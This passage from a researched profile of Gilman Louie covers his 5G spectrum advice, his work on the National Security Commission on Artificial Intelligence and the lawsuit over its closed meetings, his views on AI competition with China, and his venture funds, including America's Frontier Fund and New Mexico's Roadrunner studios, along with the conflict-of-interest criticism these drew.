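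Medin and Louie advised the Pentagon and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates civilian spectrum, to prioritize mid-band spectrum. They said the Pentagon should share some of its own, including part of the roughly 500 MHz it occupied around 4 GHz. Moving government users out of a band typically took about ten years. Sharing was faster, though the best precedent, a band near 3.5 GHz where commercial users give way to the military, had still taken more than five years. They suggested starting with the frequencies China already used, because suppliers already made phones and chips for them. In return, the Pentagon would benefit from commercial 5G, and its traffic could "hide in plain sight" among everyone else's.

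They also wanted the Pentagon to adopt an approach called zero trust, which meant assuming that foreign networks were insecure and no longer trusting users simply because they were connected. They proposed a tariff of perhaps 75% on goods with backdoors or serious security flaws, which they wanted allies to apply whatever the country of origin. This idea was less practical, because nearly all complex software has flaws and somebody would have to decide which ones were serious enough to tax.

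Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Huawei, Spectrum, Global Competition, and the Future of 5G* contrasts the board's advice on spectrum with the opposite view in a 2018 paper by scholars at Air University, who called millimetre waves critical to future military operations, especially in space. In May 2019, Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told reporters that the board's study would feed into the department's strategy, according to Pomerleau (2019), in *Pentagon studies how to secure 5G and beyond*.

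Events have mostly supported Medin and Louie. In August 2020 the White House announced that the Pentagon would share 100 MHz of spectrum just below 3.55 GHz, and carriers later bid about $22 billion for it. Verizon, which had bet heavily on millimetre waves, spent about $45 billion in 2021 on mid-band licences in the C-band, which satellite companies had been using. Medin and Louie had underestimated the C-band, expecting it to help mainly with fixed broadband in rural areas and to do little for mobile phones. Carriers and the FCC also wanted more mid-band spectrum, so it is hard to tell how much difference the report made.

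### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 to recommend how the country should develop AI for its security. Schmidt chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chairman. Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, nominated Louie.

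The commissioners divided the work into "lines of effort". According to the U.S. House of Representatives hearing record *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Louie's covered protecting and building on American advantages in AI, cooperating with other countries, and analyzing threats. In an interview for Craig Smith's podcast episode *Great Power Competition in the Digital Age with Gilman Louie*, he called for diplomats who understood technology well enough to counter China's. The commission sent Congress recommendations as it worked, and it drafted laws and executive orders to go with its final report of March 2021. The report ran to about 750 pages and made more than a hundred recommendations.

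On 12 March 2021 Louie, Schmidt, Work and Mignon Clyburn, a former FCC commissioner, appeared at a joint hearing of House Armed Services and Oversight subcommittees. In their *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021), they warned that China could overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade if current trends did not change. All four put their names to the statement, so it indicates what Louie was willing to endorse but not which ideas were his.

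The United States then relied almost entirely on foreign factories for cutting-edge chips. The commissioners wanted it to have more than one domestic source of them and to stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics. They also proposed doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies about $2 billion in 2022. A new National Technology Foundation would support the research, and public computing resources and data would let researchers outside the big companies take part.

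They called the shortage of technical staff the greatest obstacle to making the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies ready for AI by 2025. Their remedies included a Digital Service Academy to train civil servants, a reserve corps of civilian technologists and easier immigration for skilled workers. They also recommended that the United States and its allies coordinate export controls on chipmaking equipment to slow China down. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, which they thought could be lawful if a human commander authorised their use. But they wanted Russia and China to join the United States in promising that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

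The defence act for the 2021 fiscal year contained 13 provisions, most of them about the AI workforce, based on the commission's early recommendations. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 then provided about $52 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment controls the following year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

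Congress had still not met the $32 billion research funding target in May 2024, when a bipartisan group of senators urged it to do so. It gave the existing National Science Foundation a technology directorate instead of creating a separate foundation. The Congress that heard Louie testify ended without setting up the academy.

Louie has claimed a good deal of credit for the commission. In 2023 he said that most such reports are shelved, but that both parties in Congress had embraced this one, and he linked it to more than $250 billion of spending, some of it in the CHIPS Act. The commissioners did push for that law, but members of Congress had introduced a bill to subsidise chip factories in June 2020, nine months before the final report, and the pandemic chip shortage did much to win votes for it.

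### The lawsuit over closed meetings

The commissioners told the House in March 2021 that they had operated "in a transparent manner" for two years. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, had to sue to gain access to their meetings. EPIC notes that neither the full commission nor its working groups held a public meeting in the first year. Lawfare, a website on national security law, quoted a commentator who complained that outsiders could learn only that the members had met.

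EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019), filed that September, relied chiefly on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request records from government agencies, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires panels of outside advisers to open their meetings and publish their papers. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the Freedom of Information Act applied to the commission, which began to release records in January 2020.

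The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden rejected this argument in June, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Elec. Privacy Info. Ctr. v. Natl. Security Comm* (2020). Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020) explained that the members had to meet in public because they were not federal employees.

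The commission held its first public plenary meeting on 20 July 2020, which EPIC (2020) had announced two weeks earlier. The case therefore opened the preparation of the final report to the public, but it came too late to do so for the early recommendations that Congress wrote into the 2021 defence act. EPIC and the commission settled in July 2021 (EPIC, 2021), when the commission's work was nearly over.

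### His views on AI and China

Louie gives his own opinions at length in two conversations from 2023. *moonshots ep54 gilman louie global ai conflict transcript* (Diamandis, 2023) is an interview from a private summit in March, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. SNS's *Cyber-Attacks* (2024) is the text of a conference talk he gave in autumn 2023, speaking for himself and not for the government.

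Louie told Diamandis that "winning" was the wrong word for the contest with China because it implied an end, and this contest would not have one. The aim should be to lead, by which he meant that other countries should build their applications on American models and data. He argued that whoever trains a model inevitably puts biases into it, so a world that relied on Chinese models would absorb Chinese values. He did not keep to the distinction between winning and leading consistently. Half of the commission's testimony had come under the heading "Winning the Technology Competition", and later in the interview he talked about how to "win this leadership competition".

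That autumn, Louie told the conference that in the current generation of AI "compute is the thing that matters most". Compute is processing power, which for advanced AI comes from specialised chips such as Nvidia's. Most experts had once expected the country with the most data to come out ahead, he said, and that seemed to favour China, with its different attitude to privacy.

Three years later this judgement looks largely right. In April 2026 the China analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee that the United States would have the decisive advantage if the contest depended only on compute and the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. In a clip played by Hass in *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes China as second and "trailing substantially". On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department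 announced rules to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips in other countries' data centres, according to Wright's *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (2026).

Chinese companies probably would not have gone to data centres in South-East Asia for those chips if they could do as well without them. But the American lead could also come partly from researchers and investors, and Chan's "if" is important. Louie himself thought that China was faster at putting AI to use, and an advantage in chips does not determine which country does that faster.

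Louie supported export controls as long as they were narrow. He liked the Washington phrase "small yards and high fences", which means guarding a handful of technologies strictly and trading freely in the rest. He wanted China's economy to stay strong, partly because a collapse might make its government more dangerous. The November rules fit his idea of strict controls, but they also extend control from the sale of chips to their use abroad. He also worried about the supply of older chips, which carmakers had run short of. He was content for China to be an important supplier of these, but not the only one.

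Most of the dangers he described came from people misusing AI. He told the conference that a hostile country could use disinformation and cyber-attacks to win a war "before the first shot is fired", and that citizens and even governments would find it harder to tell real pictures from fake ones. He also told executives that technology was not neutral, although Silicon Valley had believed it was in the 1980s, and that a company whose products helped an authoritarian government watch its people could no longer excuse itself by saying that it only sold technology.

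Louie opposed a pause in AI development. He told Diamandis that someone had phoned him to call for a moratorium on systems that behaved like a nine-year-old and could help people build weapons. Louie answered that the code was already public, and that parents of an unruly nine-year-old train her and set rules. He argued that developers should, if anything, move faster, because the dangerous period was between the nine-year-old and thirty-year-old stages.

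This argument depends on AI becoming more trustworthy as it becomes more capable, roughly as children do. If its abilities advance faster than its training, moving faster leaves less time to correct it. Louie did not address that objection, and he said very little in either conversation about AI systems escaping human control. The closest he came was to remark that nobody could fully control or explain what generative models produced, and that a mistaken choice by a military system could kill someone.

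He did favour some regulation, such as rules against using AI to design deadly toxins. But he thought that Europe, the United States and China had all reacted badly to generative AI, Europe with regulation, the United States with lawsuits and China with the party line. He urged companies to regulate themselves before governments did it for them, and to respect local values when they sold abroad. As an example of leadership, he cited the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the Defense Innovation Board had helped to draw up, and said he had been there "when the sausage was made". He also discussed the government's role in regulating and funding responsible AI in *Gilman Louie (America's Frontier Fund, CEO of In-Q-Tel, NSCAI Comm'r)*, from In AI We Trust.

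### Intelligence boards and the Federation of American Scientists

In 2022 Louie also joined the Foreign Affairs Policy Board, which gives the Secretary of State outside advice, and the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, which tells the president how well the intelligence agencies are doing their work. Both appointments have since ended. The intelligence board seldom publishes anything, but in July 2023, while Louie was a member, it released a review of Section 702, the law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. The board urged Congress to renew the law and recommended that the Federal Bureau of Investigation stop searching the data for evidence of crimes unrelated to national security.

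National Intelligence University awards degrees to military and civilian staff of the intelligence community. Louie sat on its board of visitors in 2021 and had become chairman by the autumn of 2023. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced a plan to move the university's teaching to the Pentagon's National Defense University, so Louie may no longer be chairman.

Louie has chaired the board of the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, since at least March 2021, and its *Meet the Board of Directors* page still listed him as chair in May 2026. Scientists founded the organisation in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). It became known for its public analysis of nuclear weapons and now, according to *FAS Announces Additions to Leadership Team*, works across science and technology policy. Louie told the 2023 conference that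 the founders had been right to concentrate on how governments used the science, because scientific secrets never last long.

The federation's AI work consists mainly of policy proposals for Congress and federal agencies. It has also worked with the Future of Life Institute to study how AI could affect nuclear command, biosecurity and cyber-attacks. The institute organised the best-known call for a pause in AI development, the open letter of March 2023, so the federation has worked closely with people who disagree with its chairman about a pause.

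## Private investing: Alsop Louie Partners and America's Frontier Fund

### Alsop Louie Partners

In 2006 Louie founded the venture capital firm Alsop Louie Partners with Stewart Alsop, a former technology journalist who had become a partner at the investment firm New Enterprise Associates. According to George Mason University's profile of Louie, the firm invests in early-stage companies in cyber security, predictive analytics, education and entertainment, a mix that reflects his earlier careers in games and intelligence.

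A venture capital firm like Alsop Louie raises money from limited partners, outside investors such as pension funds that do not choose the investments. They usually commit the money for about ten years, and the firm draws on it as it finds companies to back. The firm's own partners typically take an annual fee of about 2% and a fifth of any profit. Alsop Louie's investors expected a financial return, whereas the CIA had funded In-Q-Tel, where a useful product could justify an investment even if the shares became worthless.

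NetWitness was one of two Alsop Louie investments that grew directly out of Louie's In-Q-Tel contacts. Amit Yoran, who briefly succeeded Louie at In-Q-Tel, became chief executive of NetWitness later in 2006. The company's software, which began as a tool for US intelligence agencies, recorded network traffic so that investigators could reconstruct an attack. Alsop Louie invested and Louie joined the board. The data storage company EMC bought NetWitness in 2011 and put it into its security division, RSA.

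The other was Niantic, which John Hanke, the former head of Keyhole, started inside Google. It became independent in 2015, and Alsop Louie invested early in 2016, a few months before Niantic released *Pokémon Go*, a phone game in which players walk through real streets to catch creatures that appear on a map. Investors valued Niantic at about $9 billion in 2021. In 2025 it sold its games business for $3.5 billion to Scopely, which is owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and Hanke kept the mapping technology in a new company, Niantic Spatial. Investors who bought in before *Pokémon Go* almost certainly did well even at the lower price.

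Cleversafe, a Chicago company, cut data into slices and spread them over several sites, so that no site held a complete copy and the owner could rebuild the original even if some slices were lost. In-Q-Tel backed it too, but only after Louie had left. IBM bought Cleversafe in 2015 for about $1.3 billion.

LookingGlass Cyber Solutions, which tracked threats to its customers' networks, did much worse. Louie was its chairman and, in 2021, also its chief executive. In 2023 a competitor, ZeroFox, bought it for about $26 million, less than the $35 million LookingGlass had paid for one of its own acquisitions eight years earlier. Private firms rarely publish their returns, and four companies are too few to show whether Alsop Louie's investors did well overall.

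Louie also kept up the interest in mapping that had led him to Keyhole. In 2015 he became chairman of Vricon, which made three-dimensional maps from satellite photographs. His biography at Alsop Louie lists a seat on the board of Maxar Technologies, a satellite company. Maxar took full control of Vricon in 2020, and its imagery business is now called Vantor.

### A fund for technologies that investors neglect

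In 2021, as the NSCAI was finishing its work, Louie co-founded America's Frontier Fund with Jordan Blashek, a former Marine officer who had helped set up Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture. On an early version of its website, the fund argued that American venture capital was the best in the world but too often neglected basic technologies that take a long time to pay off. A new chip material, for example, may need years of work and an expensive factory before anyone can sell it, while a software company can often start selling within months.

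Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Hidden Influence Over US Defense Spending*, a critical investigation from May 2022, notes that the commission's final report recommended something similar to America's Frontier Fund. This was an investment consortium, modelled on In-Q-Tel, through which the United States and its allies would back young AI companies whose work supported democratic values. America's Frontier Fund covered a wider range of technologies and was mainly American, although it also led the Quad Investors Network, a White House-sponsored group of investors from the United States, Australia, India and Japan.

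The fund officially launched in 2022 as a nonprofit. GovCon Wire's *America's Frontier Fund to Invest in AI, Microelectronics* lists its first interests as AI, microelectronics, 5G and 6G networks, synthetic biology, advanced manufacturing, new materials and quantum science. Its donors included Schmidt, Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel and Craigslist founder Craig Newmark, according to a CyberScoop report that OODA Loop quoted.

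The board of America's Frontier Fund also included people connected to Louie's earlier work. *Team & Board of Directors*, an early list from the fund, lists Samuel Palmisano, a former head of IBM, as chairman. The directors included Joanne Isham, one of the two CIA officials credited with the idea for In-Q-Tel, and Mignon Clyburn, who had testified to Congress beside Louie for the NSCAI.

America's Frontier Fund includes a nonprofit, which can accept donations and work on policy, but it invests through a limited partnership, Frontier Fund I, whose investors expect a profit. People often call the whole organisation a nonprofit, which is therefore misleading. On its early website, the organisation promised these limited partners "outsized returns" and founders a route from laboratory to market. It also said that it would reinvest returns in later funds and companies, but it is unclear how much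 of the profit goes to the nonprofit and how much to the people who manage the money. When MITRE's *Jordan Blashek* was written, Blashek was both managing partner of America's Frontier Fund and president of the AFF Foundation, so he led both the investing and the charitable work.

By 2026 America's Frontier Fund had three arms: its investment funds, the foundation and Roadrunner, a business that helps to create companies. Its website, *BUILD THE FUTURE WITH US* (2026), groups the investments under compute, biology, energy and manufacturing, and lists Louie and Brian Wilcove as managing partners. Blashek is no longer on the list, and Foresight Institute's *Jordan Blashek* describes him as a general partner at Overmatch Ventures, another defence and space investor.

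### The first fund and the government loans

In June 2025 Business Insider reported that America's Frontier Fund was trying to raise $315 million for its first fund. Other listings divide this into $140 million from investors and $175 million in government-backed loans. The loans would come from a joint programme of the Department of Defense and the Small Business Administration. The programme opened to applications in September 2023. The Office of Strategic Capital, the Pentagon office that helps to run it, says in its *Investment Policy Statement* (2025) that the programme's purpose is to draw more private money into technologies and supply chains vital to national security.

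The official terms fit the reported split but do not confirm it. One fund can borrow at most $175 million, according to the Office of Strategic Capital's *Investment Fund Financing*. The ratio of loans to investors' money also matches that of Mare Liberum, a fund whose terms are better documented. Mathews (2026), in *The Pentagon is committing $150M to a maritime-tech VC fund*, reported that Mare Liberum could borrow up to $150 million if it raised $120 million itself. That is $1.25 of loans for each dollar from investors, the same ratio as $175 million to $140 million.

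Mathews also names America's Frontier Fund among 17 funds on a list that the Pentagon published in early 2025. Some funds on the list already had a licence, while others had only received a "green light". A fund with a green light has passed checks on its managers, strategy and record, but it must raise private money and obtain a licence before it can borrow. Only seven of the first 18 funds had a licence when the Office of Strategic Capital described the group. A place on the list is therefore good evidence that officials approved of a fund's managers, but not that it has received any loans.

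Borrowing increases the private investors' gains and losses. Suppose the fund raises $140 million, borrows $175 million and invests it all. If its companies return 1.5 times their cost, the fund has $472.5 million. After repaying the loan, it has $297.5 million left for its investors before interest and fees, about 2.1 times their money. If the companies return only 0.8 times their cost, the fund has $252 million. The investors receive $77 million, or 0.55 times what they put in, although the companies lost only a fifth of their value.

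Interest could greatly change these results. The Small Business Administration's *Accrual Debentures* (2024) explains that interest builds up over a ten-year term and that the fund must repay any unpaid interest and the principal at the end. At an illustrative rate of 5%, compounded annually, $175 million would grow to about $285 million in ten years. The successful portfolio would then return only about 1.3 times the investors' money, less than the 1.5 times they would have earned without borrowing. In the bad case they would lose everything, and the government, which guarantees the loans, could be left with a shortfall of about $33 million. A real fund would probably owe less interest because it would borrow gradually and might repay early, but the loans would still help investors only if the companies grew faster than the debt.

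The delayed repayment suits the companies America's Frontier Fund wants to back, since a start-up that is still building a factory cannot help its investors pay interest. But Erik Bethel, a general partner at Mare Liberum and a former strategic adviser to America's Frontier Fund, told Mathews that vetting for such a loan took about ten months and cost his firm more than "six figures" in legal bills. More than 386 firms had applied and 23 had been successful, according to a Mare Liberum memo.

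### New Mexico and Roadrunner

New Mexico was an early investor in America's Frontier Fund. In November 2022, New Mexico's State Investment Council, which manages the state's savings, voted unanimously to commit $100 million. Associated Press (2022) called this the council's largest commitment to a single venture fund. The money was to come from the Severance Tax Permanent Fund, which the state built up from taxes on oil, gas and minerals. America's Frontier Fund described the sum as "up to" $100 million, since a limited partner hands over money only as the fund calls for it.

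In return, America's Frontier Fund promised to build a business in Albuquerque that would turn research into companies. New Mexico has two of the country's main nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, as well as an Air Force research laboratory and several universities, but few investors and experienced founders. OODA Loop (2022) quotes a council staff report that described the planned Roadrunner Studios as a for-profit business and the fund's first investment. Louie told the council that it would be the hub of "a nationwide virtual Silicon Valley". The firm then hoped to raise $500 million. In 2025 it was seeking $315 million, including the loans.

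Government Technology reported that Steve Weinstein, a partner at the fund, thought its studios could create two or three companies a year from the more than 11,000 patents produced in the state over thirty years. But a Los Alamos spokeswoman said that any collaboration was "in very early stages". The number of patents is also a poor guide to the number of possible businesses, because many inventions never find a buyer.

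Roadrunner Venture Studios, as the business became known, began work in 2023. It offers scientists money, recruiting help and other support, and Fortune (2024) reported that America's Frontier Fund planned similar studios across the country. About $10 million of the state's original commitment had gone to starting Roadrunner. In August 2024 the council restructured that commitment and earmarked $50 million for a new Roadrunner fund, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *State Investment Council earmarks $50M for new Roadrunner Venture Studios fund*. The often-quoted $100 million therefore overstates what New Mexico was likely to put into Louie's main fund.

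Roadrunner has since focused partly on quantum technology, which uses the behaviour of very small particles for computing, communication and measurement. In July 2026 the state and Roadrunner agreed to give Photon Queue, an Illinois company developing quantum memory, $500,000 to set up and hire in Albuquerque (Horwath, 2026, *State, Roadrunner lure Illinois quantum startup to Albuquerque*). A shared quantum laboratory opened that September with twelve tenants (Roadrunner Venture Studios, 2026, *Roadrunner Quantum Lab Opens its Doors in Albuquerque to First Twelve Tenants*).

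The state has a laboratory to show for its money. But the original promise was to found companies on Los Alamos patents, not to attract one from Illinois, and having tenants does not yet mean making a profit. New Mexico has also spread its risk by committing $416.5 million to a dozen venture firms in 2024 alone (New Mexico State Investment Council, 2025), so Louie's fund is now a modest part of a much larger venture program.

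### Conflicts of interest

Critics object that Louie advised the government to spend more in fields where he invested. The NSCAI called for public money for AI and microelectronics. As the commission was finishing its work, he and Blashek started a fund whose first interests included both. He also ran LookingGlass, a cybersecurity company, during his last year as a commissioner. In 2022, while he was chief executive of America's Frontier Fund, he joined the boards that advised the president on intelligence and the Secretary of State on foreign policy. Alsop Louie advertised that half of its partners had worked at intelligence agencies.

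The Tech Transparency Project found it unclear what would stop the fund's leaders from profiting from inside knowledge or from their influence over public investment. It also worried that the fund's backing would look like a government seal of approval. Its investigation shows that Louie and his colleagues had opportunities to benefit, but does not identify a contract or grant that he steered to one of his own companies. Many members of Congress with no stake in his funds also supported the commission's advice on chips.

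Still, America's Frontier Fund presents its connections as a reason for founders to choose it. Its 2026 website offers them "pathways to procurement", meaning help with selling to the government, and describes the foundation as providing "Access to where decisions are made". Such help can be legitimate, and In-Q-Tel's early companies badly needed it. But an investor that attracts founders by offering access to decision-makers has a clear interest in advising those decision-makers.

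The rules that applied to Louie dealt with only part of this problem. His Milken Institute biography describes him as a special government employee at the Defense Innovation Board, a status for outside experts whom the government expects to use for no more than 130 days a year. Federal law forbids them to take part in a particular matter that would affect their own finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption. One exemption lets advisory committee members work on general policy that affects their outside employer only as one of a class, but it does not cover shares they own in that employer. These advisers usually report their finances on a form that ethics officials check but the public cannot see. The boards Louie joined in 2022 generally bring in outside members under similar rules.

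These rules work best when an adviser judges a contract or a named company. They are much weaker for advice such as "spend more on microelectronics", which may benefit an investor along with hundreds of others. A technology commission needs members who know the industry, just as In-Q-Tel's board did. Publishing the members' disclosures would have let readers judge the advice, although some investors might then have refused to serve.

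Critics also raised concerns about the fund's wealthy supporters. Schmidt had chaired both the Defense Innovation Board and the NSCAI while holding stakes in technology companies. A draft press release for the fund named him as a director and one of its main donors, but the list of directors on its website did not include him. The Tech Transparency Project noted that he had invested in Rebellion Defense, which makes AI software for the military, and in other companies that could benefit from the fund's investments. In reply to later criticism of his role in semiconductor policy, a spokesperson told the Tech Transparency Project that Schmidt had volunteered his time to the government. That statement does not address the critics' concern about his investments.

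*The New York Times* reported in 2022 that the fund had asked members of Congress for $1 billion. A direct grant that large would have given a small group of donors and investors great influence over public money. The loan programme is better in this respect because funds must compete for loans, raise private money first and repay what they borrow.

The most embarrassing episode came in February 2023. The Intercept's *White House-Linked Venture Capital Fund Boasts China War Would Be Great* (2023) reported on a recording from a finance event in Manhattan, which Jack Poulson of the watchdog group Tech Inquiry had published. A man who gave his name as "Tom", standing in for Blashek, said that "if the China-Taiwan situation happens, some of our investments will 10x, like overnight". His example was a component with a total market of $200 million that companies worth $50 billion depended on. If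 only China made it, a war would sharply raise the value of any other supplier. The fund did not respond to The Intercept.

The remark was crass, but the same reasoning justifies the fund, which aims to build American sources of critical parts before a crisis makes them scarce. The remark does not show that anyone at the fund wanted a war, and "Tom" was not Louie. But Louie was then an adviser to both the president and the State Department, and according to his own representative, a war over Taiwan would have made some of his fund's investments far more valuable.
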